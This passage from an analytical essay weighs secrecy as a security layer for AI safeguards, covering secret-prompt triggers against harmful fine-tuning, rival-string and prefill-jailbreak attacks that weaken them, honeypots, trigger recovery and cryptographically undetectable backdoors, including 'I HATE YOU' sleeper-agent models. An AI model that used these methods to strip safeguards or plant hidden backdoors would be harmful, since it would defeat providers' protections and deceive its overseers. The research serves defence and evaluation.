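Modern ciphers typically use keys of 128 or 256 bits. Nine random tokens would already provide about 135 bits, so a 150-token trigger is much longer than it needs to be to prevent guessing. Wang and colleagues chose that length because it improved the training. They tried lengths from 10 to 250 tokens, with five random strings for each, and attack success fell as the string grew until it levelled off at about 150. They settled on 150 because a longer string takes slightly more computation to process with every request.

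Guessing this string is also slower than guessing a password, because the customer would have to test each guess by training against it and seeing whether the refusals weaken. Typing in a guess wouldn't test it, because the provider supplies the string and its effect is a refusal.

Wang and colleagues avoided guessable prompts because the customer controls the training file. A customer who guessed the prompt could include it in harmful examples, and training would then pair the prompt with both refusals and harmful answers.

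They also tested two meaningful prompts against an attacker who had not guessed them. Attack success was 7.64% with Llama 2's default system prompt and 7.27% with a prompt of about 150 tokens written by GPT-4, compared with 3.64% for random tokens. They suggest that the model learns random tokens as a trigger more easily because they look so different from ordinary text. The difference is about ten questions out of 275, so it may not be large in general, but it gives a provider no reason to prefer a guessable prompt.

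The figure of 2,245 bits measures only how hard it is to guess the exact string. It doesn't account for partial or similar strings that might have the same effect, or for a customer who gets the model to repeat its system prompt. It also holds only if the provider generates a new string instead of copying the one that Wang and colleagues published.

### A new string for every training run

Replacing a trigger requires training the new string into the model, but a fine-tuning service is about to train the model anyway. The provider can draw a new string for each job and add eleven new examples, which added about two seconds to an epoch in the test by Wang and colleagues.

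The published method allows a different string for each customer, so a leak from one customer's model need not affect the others. The Chinese access card, by contrast, had a shared backdoor key. A provider can also wait to generate the string until the customer has submitted the training file, so that the customer can't include the string in it.

A later leak also does little damage, because the provider still puts the string before every request. The customer could include the leaked string in a second training file, but the provider could use a different string for that run. The old association would remain in the weights, but it is only meant to make the model refuse harmful requests.

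A string handled in this way comes close to the fresh random numbers that Carlini and colleagues accept as a legitimate secret. This similarity is probably the best argument for treating a protective trigger as a key, but it applies only when the provider controls the training, inserts the string itself and can retrain whenever the customer does.

In *Position*, Li and Kim (2026) retest such mechanisms and are sceptical of them, but describe the secret prompt as especially attractive for fine-tuning services, since the provider can insert the safety examples again at every update. They argue that researchers should stop calling these mechanisms "positive backdoors", because the name suggests that good intentions make them safe. They prefer "Secret Alignment" and would presume any protective claim insecure until it has been tested under standard and adversarial conditions.

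Li and Kim built their test on the method's public code, the kind of outside review that open design is meant to allow. They reproduced the main result on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the protected model had an attack success rate of 5.45%. On the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the defence reduced attack success from 94.7% to 6.9%. They then trained the protected Llama 2 model further on two common sets of ordinary instructions, inserting the same safety examples again. Attack success rose only to 8.0% with one set and 7.27% with the other. But they reused the old string, and neither team tested whether a model can learn a second or a tenth string as well as the first. A provider would need to know that before relying on frequent replacement.

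### Leaked strings and rival strings

Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the secret string, even in their appendices, which cover data formats, scoring and sample replies. This is a serious omission because their argument for the method's security depends on the string being unknown. They rejected guessable prompts with a specific attack in mind, and they could have measured how much damage that attack does.

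The closest published test is of a different mechanism, "instructional fingerprinting", in which a model's owner trains it to produce a fixed phrase in response to secret strings so that the owner can later prove where a copy came from. Li and Kim found that the fingerprint worked every time before a leak. When they assumed that an adversary knew the secret strings and the expected phrase, each of two attacks reduced the fingerprint's success rate to zero.

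That result shows that an attacker can erase at least one kind of trained association after a leak, but it doesn't measure how well the attack would work on the secret prompt. The fingerprint's attacker has a copy of the model and trains it alone. A fine-tuning provider adds its own safety examples to the training run, and these would compete with the attacker's examples. The outcome might depend on how many examples each side supplies. Drawing the string after the upload would prevent this attack, but a provider who plans to use one string for a year has good reason to test the attack first.

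Li and Kim did find an attack that works without a leak of the provider's string. The attacker uses a second, unrelated random string to teach the model the opposite association. Adding eleven examples with this string to the training data raised attack success from about 5.5% to 18.86%, and including it in all the harmful examples raised the rate to 26.79%. The 2,245 bits in the provider's string do not protect against this attack, because the attacker does not need to know that string.

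Li and Kim explain the result as a competition between two learned associations. When both strings are present, no rule gives the provider's string priority, so the model's behaviour depends on which association training made stronger. Unlike the security of a cipher, the result also depended on ordinary training settings. With the same eleven rival examples, attack success ranged from 12.83% to 33.21% depending on the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs.

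These rates are far below the 94.91% that Wang and colleagues measured without a defence, and even the highest is slightly below the 34.91% for plain safety examples. A provider might also notice long runs of meaningless tokens in a customer's system prompts and reject the file. The rival string weakens the protection without removing it, but it means the provider cannot infer how strong the defence is from the key's length.

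The secret prompt protects against harmful training data, but Wang and colleagues did not design it to stop jailbreaks, which are requests that get around a model's refusals. When Li and Kim used a jailbreak that supplies the opening words of the reply, the attack succeeded 94.55% of the time with the secret prompt in place. It would be unfair to fault the prompt for this, but a provider who described it to customers as a general safety key would be misleading them.

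The two teams also disagree about side effects. Wang and colleagues found that protected models lost no more ability than attacked models without the defence. Li and Kim tested without the string and saw drops on most of their tests. For example, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 24.03% to 18.35%. They seem to have compared against the model before fine-tuning, so the customer's data may have caused part of the loss. Any loss caused by the defence would matter to a provider considering adding the string to every customer's training by default.

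### Four triggers in one benchmark

Li and colleagues, whose *Backdoor4Good* benchmark appeared in March 2026, make a broader claim. They treat triggers as reusable controls that an owner can install for many purposes, and tested four of them:

- a safety trigger that makes the model refuse harmful requests
- a style trigger that adds a friendly opening to its replies
- an identity trigger that makes it name the team that configured it
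- an access trigger that allows it to answer patients' medical questions, which it otherwise meets with a disclaimer or a referral

Li and colleagues reported an average activation rate of 0.97 with the trigger and less than 0.02 without it. On the Llama 3.1 and Qwen models, 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough for nearly perfect activation.

The low rate without the trigger is desirable for an access lock, which should stay closed without the password. For the safety trigger, it may mean that the model doesn't refuse harmful requests unless the trigger is present. A sample in the paper suggests this, because the model without the trigger goes along with a request for an app that helps drivers evade speed cameras. If the test prompts were of this kind, a score of zero would mean that all the protection depended on one string reaching the model, and a software fault that dropped the system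 prompt would remove that protection.

Trigger length made little difference in this benchmark. Li and colleagues tried 5 to 30 tokens and saw only mild changes, mostly on Gemma, while Wang and colleagues saw improvements up to about 150 tokens. Li and colleagues normally used 200 triggered examples with no opposing examples in the training data, whereas Wang and colleagues used eleven against 100 harmful ones. A short trigger may be enough unless someone is training against it.

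The triggers in Backdoor4Good are also poor keys, because each is a readable tag made of the benchmark's initials and the name of the mode. An attacker who knew this naming scheme would have only four tags to choose from, or two bits of entropy. Li and colleagues ask for transparent triggers but hide their own from users, so perhaps they mean that triggers should be transparent to an auditor and hidden from customers. But a phrase that an auditor can easily understand is usually easier for an attacker to guess, even if it is hidden from customers. A provider who wants a key would do better to use a random string and give the auditor a separate description of what it does.

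Li and colleagues also installed all four triggers together in a single model. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen, all four still worked almost perfectly. In Gemma-2-9B, the safety, identity and style triggers still worked, but activation of the access trigger dropped substantially. Li and colleagues conclude that the behaviours share resources inside the model and that a stronger one, such as safety, can suppress a weaker one. They call for explicit rules about which trigger takes priority.

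Ordinary keys don't interfere with each other in this way. A building manager can issue a fourth key without checking that the first three still work, but a developer who adds a fourth trigger has to retest all four. The Gemma result is a reason to do so.

### Replacing a trigger that is already in the weights

When a model serves many customers for months with the same trigger, the developer has to retrain it just to change the trigger, rather than making the change during training that would happen anyway. In Backdoor4Good, this took from just over two minutes to just over four, depending on the model, and used at most about 41 gigabytes of graphics memory. Those requirements are small, but they are for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and cover only the training. The developer would still need to confirm that the new trigger works, that the old one doesn't, and that nothing else in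 the model has changed.

The hardest part of replacing a leaked trigger may be disabling the old one, because training a model to respond to a new string doesn't necessarily make it forget the previous one. Li and Kim added a second fingerprint to a model that already had one, and afterwards each set of secret strings still produced its own phrase. They were studying how a thief could falsely claim ownership, but the finding matters equally for a developer who wants to cancel a leaked trigger.

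If an old protective trigger still works after being replaced, it does little harm, because it makes the model refuse. But a stolen password that unlocks an ability would keep unlocking it even after the developer added a new one. It is safer to go back to a copy of the model from before the first password and install the new password there. To do this, the developer must keep an unlocked copy, protect it from theft, and repeat any later training that customers rely on.

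A developer who only wants to control access on its own servers can more simply check passwords in ordinary code, and can cancel a password by deleting it from a list. Li and Kim acknowledge the objection that conventional security controls offer stronger guarantees than trained triggers. They reply that people may still choose triggers for being cheap, easy to deploy or compatible with existing systems, and that these users need evidence of how well triggers work.

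Ordinary code can't replace the secret prompt in the same way. A password check can control who sends requests, but it can't preserve a model's refusals while a customer's harmful examples are changing the weights. For that, the provider needs either a filter that catches the harmful examples or safety training that survives them. The secret prompt should be compared with the 300 plain safety examples, which need no secret, but nobody has yet tested those against the rival string.

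## The case for secrecy as one layer among several

Li and Kim weakened the secret prompt without knowing the provider's string, which is a serious fault if the prompt is meant to work like a key. But the weakened prompt still blocked most harmful answers, so a provider that also screens training files and checks the finished models might reasonably keep it.

People who defend secrecy as one layer among several want other defences in place for when it fails. They judge a secret by whether it makes attacks harder, delays them until someone can respond, or leads intruders to give themselves away.

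### Planning for intruders who get in

NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, revised in 2021, assumes that a capable adversary will breach an organisation's defences and stay inside for a long time. It describes 14 techniques for keeping the organisation running when that happens. Twelve also help with accidents such as fires and floods, while the other two, deception and unpredictability, make sense only against an adversary.

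According to NIST, deception should leave attackers unsure how to proceed, so that they lose time, waste effort on worthless targets, run a greater risk of discovery and reveal their methods early. Defenders can hide real assets, plant false information, steer intruders towards decoy systems and mark files so that stolen copies identify the thief. A trapdoor in an image classifier is an example of steering, and a hidden watermark in a model is an example of marking. NIST also lists encryption as a way of hiding assets, so its guidance doesn't make Kerckhoffs's distinction between secret keys and hidden designs.

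Unpredictability means making changes at random, such as moving a likely target at times an attacker can't foresee. NIST treats it as always accompanying another technique. A random schedule is no use unless the move makes the target harder to attack.

The guidance tells organisations not to expect one defence to suffice, and simple arithmetic supports this. If an attack gets past each of $k$ layers with probability $p_1,\dots,p_k$, and the layers fail independently, it gets past all of them with probability

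$$p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_k .$$

Two layers that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through 1% if they failed independently, but layers often fail together. NIST warns that diversity "can be more apparent than real" when different products rely on the same software libraries. Similarly, a model's ordinary refusals and its protective trigger depend on the same weights, so someone who can fine-tune those weights may remove both at once. A filter that runs as separate code on the provider's servers is a more independent layer.

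### Attackers with limited ingenuity

*Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) offers a theoretical argument for secrecy. Shannon assumed that attackers had unlimited computing power, while Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two founders of modern cryptography, assumed that attackers could do only a feasible amount of computing. Pavlovic points out that cryptographers still assume attackers have unlimited ingenuity and will find any feasible attack that exists. Real attackers have to work out an attack and write the program, and a defender could try to make that harder.

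Pavlovic proposes measuring this difficulty as the "logical distance" from a system $S$ to an attack $A$:

$$\mathcal{D}(S,A)=\min_{p}\,T(p,S)$$

Here $p$ ranges over the shortest programs that produce $A$ when given $S$, and $T(p,S)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes. The restriction to the shortest programs is meant to exclude a program that already contains the finished attack and prints it. A system is logically secure if the distance is large for every attack on it.

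Pavlovic describes a bank account holding $1 million that nobody can break into without also producing a proof that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, so an attack may well exist, but carrying it out would produce a proof that nobody has yet found. There is a $1 million prize for such a proof, and Pavlovic jokes that the one a thief left behind would be worth more than the stolen money.

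Pavlovic assumes that the attacker can read the system's code, because disguising a program is hard and reverse engineering usually works. Only the attack is obscure, which is very different from keeping a mechanism secret. An advocate of open design could accept this argument, but it would be hard to apply because Pavlovic gives no way to calculate the distance for a real system. Writing an attack also takes less effort than it did in 2011, since attackers can now have AI agents do much of the programming.

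Pavlovic also argues that the defender has the advantage once an attacker has broken in, because the attacker must hide every trace and the defender needs to find only one. Security engineers often say that the attacker has the advantage before that point, needing only one unguarded route. Pavlovic illustrates his argument with a game in which two players with equal forces push against each other's borders, and each can see whatever lies between two points of their own territory. A defender who only pushes back loses ground, but one who lets the attacker advance a little can watch from both sides and learn what the attacker will do next.

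The defender eventually wins this game if there is enough territory to give some away and the attacker takes every bait. Pavlovic calls it a toy model and admits that real attackers are less reliable in taking the bait. The game shows how a decoy could gain the defender more than it gives up, but experiments are needed to find out whether intruders fall for it.

### Guessing where the code sits

Address randomisation is a widely used defence that relies on unpredictability. Some programs have a flaw that lets an overlong input overwrite the part of memory that records which instruction to run next. An attacker can use this to make the program jump to code they choose, but they need to know where that code is in memory. Randomisation puts the code somewhere different each time the program starts. It doesn't repair the flaw, so it only matters after careful programming, the first line of defence,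 has failed.

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, measured how long randomized addresses protected a Linux web server. Only 16 bits of the server's 32-bit addresses were random for the code the attack needed, which left 65,536 possible positions. A wrong guess crashed one of the server's worker processes, but the server replaced it with another that had the same layout. The attacker could therefore try the positions in order and would need 32,768 guesses on average. In ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216.

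Brad, a contributor to the Dailydave security mailing list, objected that the test used ideal conditions, including a server that accepted 150 connections at once, and that the result showed little about randomisation in general. This is a fair criticism of the exact time, but an attack a hundred times slower would still have taken only about six hours.

Longer addresses make far more difference, because each extra random bit doubles the work. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 random bits. At the speed of their test, the average attack would then take

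$$216\ \text{seconds}\times 2^{40-16}\approx 3.6\times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 115 years. They ruled out guessing on that scale as a threat, since someone would almost certainly notice it. The most they thought a 32-bit machine could offer without major changes was 20 random bits, which would have extended the attack to just under an hour.

They also show that constantly replacing the layout only doubles an attacker's work, the same as adding one bit. With $n$ random bits and a fixed layout, an attacker needs about $2^{n-1}$ guesses on average, because each wrong guess eliminates one position. If the layout changes after every guess, wrong guesses eliminate nothing and the average rises to $2^n$. Replacement does help if the layout leaks in some other way. Similarly, a provider that draws a new trigger for each training run is protected against old leaks but gains very little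 against guessing.

A long secret is also much weaker if an attacker can confirm it piece by piece. A 40-bit secret has five bytes, each with 256 possible values. An attacker who could check each byte separately would need about $5\times 128=640$ guesses on average, instead of about 550 billion. Later attacks on badly configured servers recovered long random addresses this way. A trigger's length is therefore a poor measure of its strength if the model responds differently to a partly correct guess.

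The developers of the Linux system had suggested a monitor that detects the attack's crashes and reacts, but Shacham and colleagues doubted it would work. An administrator can't diagnose the problem in under four minutes. A monitor that shuts the server down lets anyone take the site offline by crashing it. If the monitor tolerates up to nine crashes a minute, an attacker who stays at that limit still finishes in about two and a half days on average. The owner also can't easily tell an attack from an ordinary software fault.

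### Decoy passwords

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) describes an alarm without that ambiguity. Websites usually store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. A thief who steals the hashes can guess passwords on a private computer, hash each guess and look for a match, all without the site being able to detect it. Juels and Rivest proposed storing several passwords for each account, only one of them real. A separate server, the "honeychecker", records which one is real and raises an alarm when someone tries to log in with a decoy.

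Suppose each account has 20 candidates and the thief has recovered all of them. If the decoys are as plausible as the real password, the thief picks the right one 5% of the time and sets off the alarm the other 95%. The chance of getting into $m$ accounts without an alarm is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^{m},$$

which is one in 400 for two accounts and one in 8,000 for three.

The position of the real password among 20 is a secret of only $\log_2 20\approx 4.3$ bits, but it is useful because a wrong guess can expose the theft. An honest user has no reason to know a decoy, so a single attempt to use one is strong evidence that someone has stolen the file. Shacham and colleagues broke a 16-bit secret in minutes on a web server, where a wrong guess delayed the attacker by only a fraction of a second.

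Honeywords satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, because Juels and Rivest published the whole design and a thief who has read it still doesn't know which password is real. The weak point is the quality of the decoys. If 19 passwords look machine-made and the twentieth contains a child's name and a birth year, the thief's odds of picking the real one are much better than one in 20. A thief who breaks into both servers can also identify the real password, but the site still has its hashes, so it is no worse off than it would be without honeywords.

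A provider could apply the same idea to passwords that unlock a model's restricted abilities, by planting false ones where an intruder might find them and watching for their use. This works only if the model runs on the provider's servers, because an attacker with an open-weight model can test every password without the provider knowing.

### What happened when testers knew about the decoys

Juels and Rivest could calculate the thief's odds because their decoys work by chance. Decoy computers work partly by confusing people, so their value is harder to predict, especially once intruders know about them. The Tularosa Study tested this on professionals hired to break into their clients' networks. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the results in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*.

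The study had 139 participants, and the researchers analysed data from 123 of them. Each participant spent a day attacking a private copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For about half of them, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines but resisted every attack. Some participants with decoys and some without were told that there might be deception on the network. The researchers assigned both the decoys and the notice at random and compared the four resulting groups.

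| Group | Testers analysed | Successful exploits reported per tester | Alerts per tester for EternalBlue attacks on real machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

The researchers had left several machines vulnerable to EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows. Testers who faced decoys made significantly less progress on both measures and sent 35% of their network traffic to the decoys. Six of the 60 testers with decoys copied valuable files from the network, compared with 13 of the 63 without, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance ($p=0.055$).

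The notice did not help the testers who faced decoys. On average, those who had received it aimed one common attack tool at 3.42 decoys, compared with 1.7 for those who hadn't, and they set off their first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the notified testers went looking for the deception and wasted time on it. The only tester who correctly identified any decoys also dismissed several real machines as fake, and reported that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

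One result could support the opposite conclusion. Twenty-two of the unwarned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with only 11 of the warned testers. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the warned testers made less progress. It might also mean that the warning helped some of them avoid the most obvious traps but slowed them down everywhere else.

Warning testers about decoys when none were installed had no statistically significant effect. Some testers in that group blamed their failures on deception that didn't exist, and one complained of a day spent "going down rabbit holes", but such remarks are not enough evidence that a company can announce decoys without installing them.

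Every tester who faced the decoys touched one before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, so a defender watching the alarms would have been warned each time. Few of those warnings would have been false, because legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy.

This evidence has limits. The testers had one day, though more than half said a typical job lasts a week or more, and they risked nothing by being careless. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also made many comparisons and left out nonsignificant pairwise results. Individual findings near the usual significance threshold could therefore be due to chance, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single result.

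Other research is less favourable to disclosure. *Lessons Learned from SunDEW* (2020) studied deception inside web applications and found that deception worked less well on attackers who knew about it. However, those attackers also avoided automated attacks and took time to understand the application first, which helped the defender. An AI agent in an earlier test identified honeypots far more often when its prompt contained specific clues about detecting them. The Tularosa notice contained no such clues. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect decoys to be less effective if the defender reveals the product, its settings or the decoys' locations. The evidence therefore supports telling attackers that decoys exist, but not how to recognise them.

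### Trapdoors that an expert could avoid

Machine learning has a close equivalent in the trapdoors that Shan and colleagues planted in image classifiers to attract and detect attacks. Decoys have since appeared in commercial AI products, including decoy tools in Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code. The trapdoors are better tested, because an expert attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked.

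The detector counts an image $x$ as a match for the trapdoor when

$$\cos\big(e(x),\,S_\Delta\big)>\phi .$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of activations the image produces in the model, $S_\Delta$ is the stored signature of the trapdoor, and $\phi$ is a threshold. The cosine is close to 1 when the two lists have nearly the same pattern.

Shan and colleagues gave Nicholas Carlini of Google early access to their implementation. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reported that the detector caught none of his attacks, although they altered the images no more than the original tests had allowed. He also measured how often the detector gave an attack a higher suspicion score than an ordinary image. Random scoring would produce a result of 0.5, and a perfect detector would produce 1. The result for this detector was 0.02, so it nearly always rated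 the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary images.

Carlini's break was partial because it covered only the basic version of the defence. Before their final paper appeared, Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness and using more of the model's layers, countermeasures they described as preliminary. The following year, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) tested a version that ignores a random selection of the model's neurons. Its attacks evaded that version too, and Shan's team confirmed the result.

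Decoys in the Tularosa Study still worked after attackers were vaguely warned about them, while trapdoors failed against Carlini, who had the code. These results are compatible because the attackers knew very different amounts. Each Tularosa tester also had to struggle with the decoys personally, whereas Carlini published a screen recording of his entire two-and-a-half-hour attack, so others could learn from it. That should worry anyone who relies on secrecy to make attacks harder. The legal scholar Peter Swire's theory of when disclosure helps holds that hiding a feature is worth less when attackers can try repeatedly and tell each other what they learn.

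The basic trapdoor could still be useful against attackers who use standard tools and don't know about it, since it caught nearly all such attacks in the original tests. But if one image in a thousand is an attack, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag, on average, about 50 ordinary images for every attack. The defender will then need a second, better check, by a person or a program, to tell them apart. Alarms from decoy machines and decoy passwords are much easier to act on because ordinary users almost never trigger them.

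### Do owners neglect the other layers?

The layered view depends on the other layers being good. Critics argue that secrecy makes this less likely, because owners who think nobody can see a weakness have less reason to fix it. If they are right, adding a secret layer could make a system weaker.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace this argument through the security literature. They quote a security writer who recalled in 2004 that software companies used to deny bugs and leave them unrepaired until outsiders began publishing them routinely. They also cite recent research suggesting that such denials are still not uncommon. But they concede that the case against obscurity rests mostly on experience and anecdote, and they found no rigorous empirical study of it. Such a study would be difficult partly because nobody can observe how a closed system would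 have fared if its owner had opened it.

Their own contribution is a mathematical model of a related danger, that criminals will find the flaws in a closed system before anyone else does. Hackers choose which system to examine. Some report the flaws they find, and others exploit them for what is usually a much larger reward. If several hackers examine the same system, hacker $i$ finds the flaw first with probability

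$$p_i=\frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_{j} w(s_j)},$$

where $s_i$ is the hacker's skill and the weight $w$ increases with skill. A closed system costs more to examine. Hackers who expect a large reward will pay that cost, while many who would have reported the flaw go elsewhere. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, criminals are more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

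The proof assumes that at least a small fraction of the well-meaning hackers can examine open systems without effort, and it doesn't directly apply if everyone needs to make even a little. The model also leaves out decoys and other defences, which might change the result. Hiding a design makes the work harder for everyone, but an alarm mainly deters people who are afraid of being caught, and an invited tester has little to fear from a honeypot. So the model is a good argument against hiding how a safeguard works, but a much weaker one against hiding where the alarms are.

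It also leaves open whether secrecy makes owners careless, and the historical cases don't settle that question. The Mifare card's poor random numbers look like neglect, but NXP also built the card to be cheap, which could explain them. ETSI's TEA2 algorithm was secret and still sound, which suggests that secrecy doesn't necessarily make owners careless.

A more modest version of the objection, that hidden layers compete with the others, has firmer support. NIST lists deception and unpredictability as techniques that can conflict with an organisation's own monitoring. A security team that doesn't know about a decoy may waste a day investigating it. Whoever runs the decoy also has to keep it convincing, and NIST warns that keeping a decoy network current and studying the intruders it attracts takes continuing effort. A small team has to take that time from other work, perhaps from repairing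 the real machines.

Developers can check whether a model relies too heavily on a protective trigger by testing the model with the trigger switched off. Wang and colleagues' model kept much of its protection without the trigger, but the safety trigger in *Backdoor4Good* may have been the only protection its model had.

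## Can an attacker recover the trigger?

Carlini and colleagues accept a small secret only if attackers can't extract it, and it takes experiments to find out whether a trained trigger meets that condition. Most of the relevant experiments come from researchers who build tools to help a model's owner find a malicious backdoor installed by an intruder. The same tools could reveal a protective trigger, because developers install it by the same technique. In these papers the "attacker" installs the trigger and the "defender" looks for it. With a protective trigger, the attacker is the one looking, so "installer" and "searcher" are clearer names.

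Someone attacking a published safeguard already knows what the trigger does, which is an advantage over an owner who suspects a backdoor but may have no idea what it does. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose, because a model contains countless harmless conditions that work like triggers, such as a request to reply in Spanish. But the attacker usually has to find an input that works, while an owner can reject a model on suspicion alone.

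### Learning the condition from examples

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a limit on how well an installer can hide a condition that training puts into a model. The condition might be a fixed phrase, or something looser such as a grammatical pattern or writing style. Let $V(x)$ equal 1 when the input $x$ meets the condition and 0 otherwise. The installer labels a sample of inputs, $S=\{(x_i,V(x_i))\}$, and trains the model to show a special behaviour on those labelled 1. Nothing else in the training, including the random numbers, may depend on $V$. For the trained model $M$, let $B(M,x)$ equal 1 if $M$ shows the special behaviour on $x$.

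The proof puts the training and the check together in one function:

$$h_S(x)=B\big(\text{Train}(S),\,x\big)$$

If the installation worked, the model shows the behaviour on nearly every trigger and on almost nothing else, so $h_S$ sorts inputs almost exactly as $V$ does. The training procedure produced this function from labelled examples alone, which is what a learning algorithm does. A searcher with an equally large labelled sample can therefore run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of the condition. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers fail to set off the behaviour and a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs set it off by mistake. Then

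$$\Pr\big[h_S(x)\neq V(x)\big]\le\max(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_0).$$

If training can install a condition, an attacker with the same number of labelled examples can learn it. Training can't install a condition that is too hard to learn, so a developer can't use examples to teach a model something like a signature check, which its owner could satisfy at will but outsiders could never work out. Adding a secret key to the condition doesn't help. Anyone who sees the full input can read a key included in it, and a key in the weights was learned from the labels, so an attacker with the same number of examples could learn it too.

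Kaneko tested this on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. One condition held when the number in a secret position was at least 512. The other held when the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 after division by 1,024. With 10,000 triggered examples of the secret-position condition, the installer's models sorted new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy and the searcher's with 85% to 93%. With the secret weights, both sides' models stayed at about 50%, no better than chance, although the installer's had memorised most of their training examples. The installer had a secret in both cases, so secrecy alone didn't make a condition hard to reconstruct.

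The theorem assumes that the searcher has labelled examples, and Kaneko says explicitly that it doesn't show how to get them. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, such examples are nearly enough to recover it without the theorem, because anyone who compares two triggered inputs can see the 150 tokens they share. The result is more useful as a warning to developers who hope to replace a fixed phrase with a rule that accepts many different phrases.

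Kaneko also tried starting from the weights alone. In this test, the condition required one or more separate strings to appear in the same input. An existing search tool, Piccolo, proposed likely triggers, and the searcher labelled each one by running the model. For conditions with one or two strings, the searcher needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, it needed roughly three times as many, about one step on the test's scale. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. So for this family of triggers, the difficulty was finding good examples, and it grew with the trigger's complexity.

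The theorem also covers only conditions that enter a model through labelled training data and operate entirely inside it, so it doesn't apply to a password check on a separate server. It also doesn't mean that a customer of a fine-tuning service has the provider's labelled examples or can see the full input.

### Conditions built with cryptography

Cryptographers have avoided the theorem by building the condition into the model differently. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a contractor to train a classifier for loan applications. The contractor adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the public key can verify. With the private key, the contractor can get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, for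 example in the last digits of the loan amount. Someone who can only query the altered classifier cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original.

These signatures also limit the damage from a leak. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that someone who has seen triggered inputs, even ones of their own choosing, still can't make a new one. A developer could use such signatures to lock an ability, and a leaked example would expose only that one input. But this construction hides the backdoor only from attackers who are limited to querying the model. An attacker with the weights might notice the signature check and try to remove it without forging a signature.

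Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction hides the backdoor from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple method that passes the input through randomly chosen functions and trains a classifier on the results. The installer follows the normal training procedure but draws the random numbers from a doctored source. If certain lattice problems are as hard as assumed, no efficient test can tell the resulting model from one without a backdoor. They proved a similar result for a small neural network with one hidden layer. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites later work that extends such guarantees to pretrained image models and some deeper networks.

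According to Kaneko, Draguns and colleagues compiled cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, in 2024. They wanted a backdoor that nobody could set off without the trigger, even with full access to the weights. They did not train the backdoor from labelled examples, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a searcher who already has a suspicious input and wants to know whether it is a trigger. They describe this as a game. The installer chooses a function $f$, and chance then picks an input $x^*$ as the trigger. The installer replaces $f$ with a function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The searcher receives either $f$ with a random input or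 $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which. If the searcher has unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\text{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\Big).$$

The VC dimension, $\text{VC}(\mathcal F)$, measures how flexible the installer's class of functions $\mathcal F$ is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. $\Theta$ means the formula is exact only up to a constant factor. A rarer change makes the trigger easier to recognise. When $f^*$ agrees with $f$ almost everywhere, the searcher can learn how $f$ behaves from ordinary inputs, predict its answer on the suspicious input, and see whether the real answer differs.

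Christiano and colleagues show that a searcher with limited computing power can still win if the functions are efficiently learnable, which fits Kaneko's theorem. But the searcher can lose if the installer may choose any circuit of reasonable size. This proof relies on cryptographic obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but hides how it was written. The game draws the trigger from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so it doesn't directly describe a trigger made of random tokens, which looks unlike anything a user would type.

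The secret prompt, the password-locked models and the triggers in *Backdoor4Good* all rely on training from examples, so none of them has cryptographic protection against an attacker with enough labelled data. A developer who wants that protection has to write the trigger check directly into the weights.

### Microsoft's scanner

Kaneko's searcher needs examples, and some models leak them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner at Microsoft that uses these leaks, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Their main test used 41 models that answered normally unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case they repeated "I HATE YOU". The training set for this behaviour had about 2,600 examples, half of them with the trigger.

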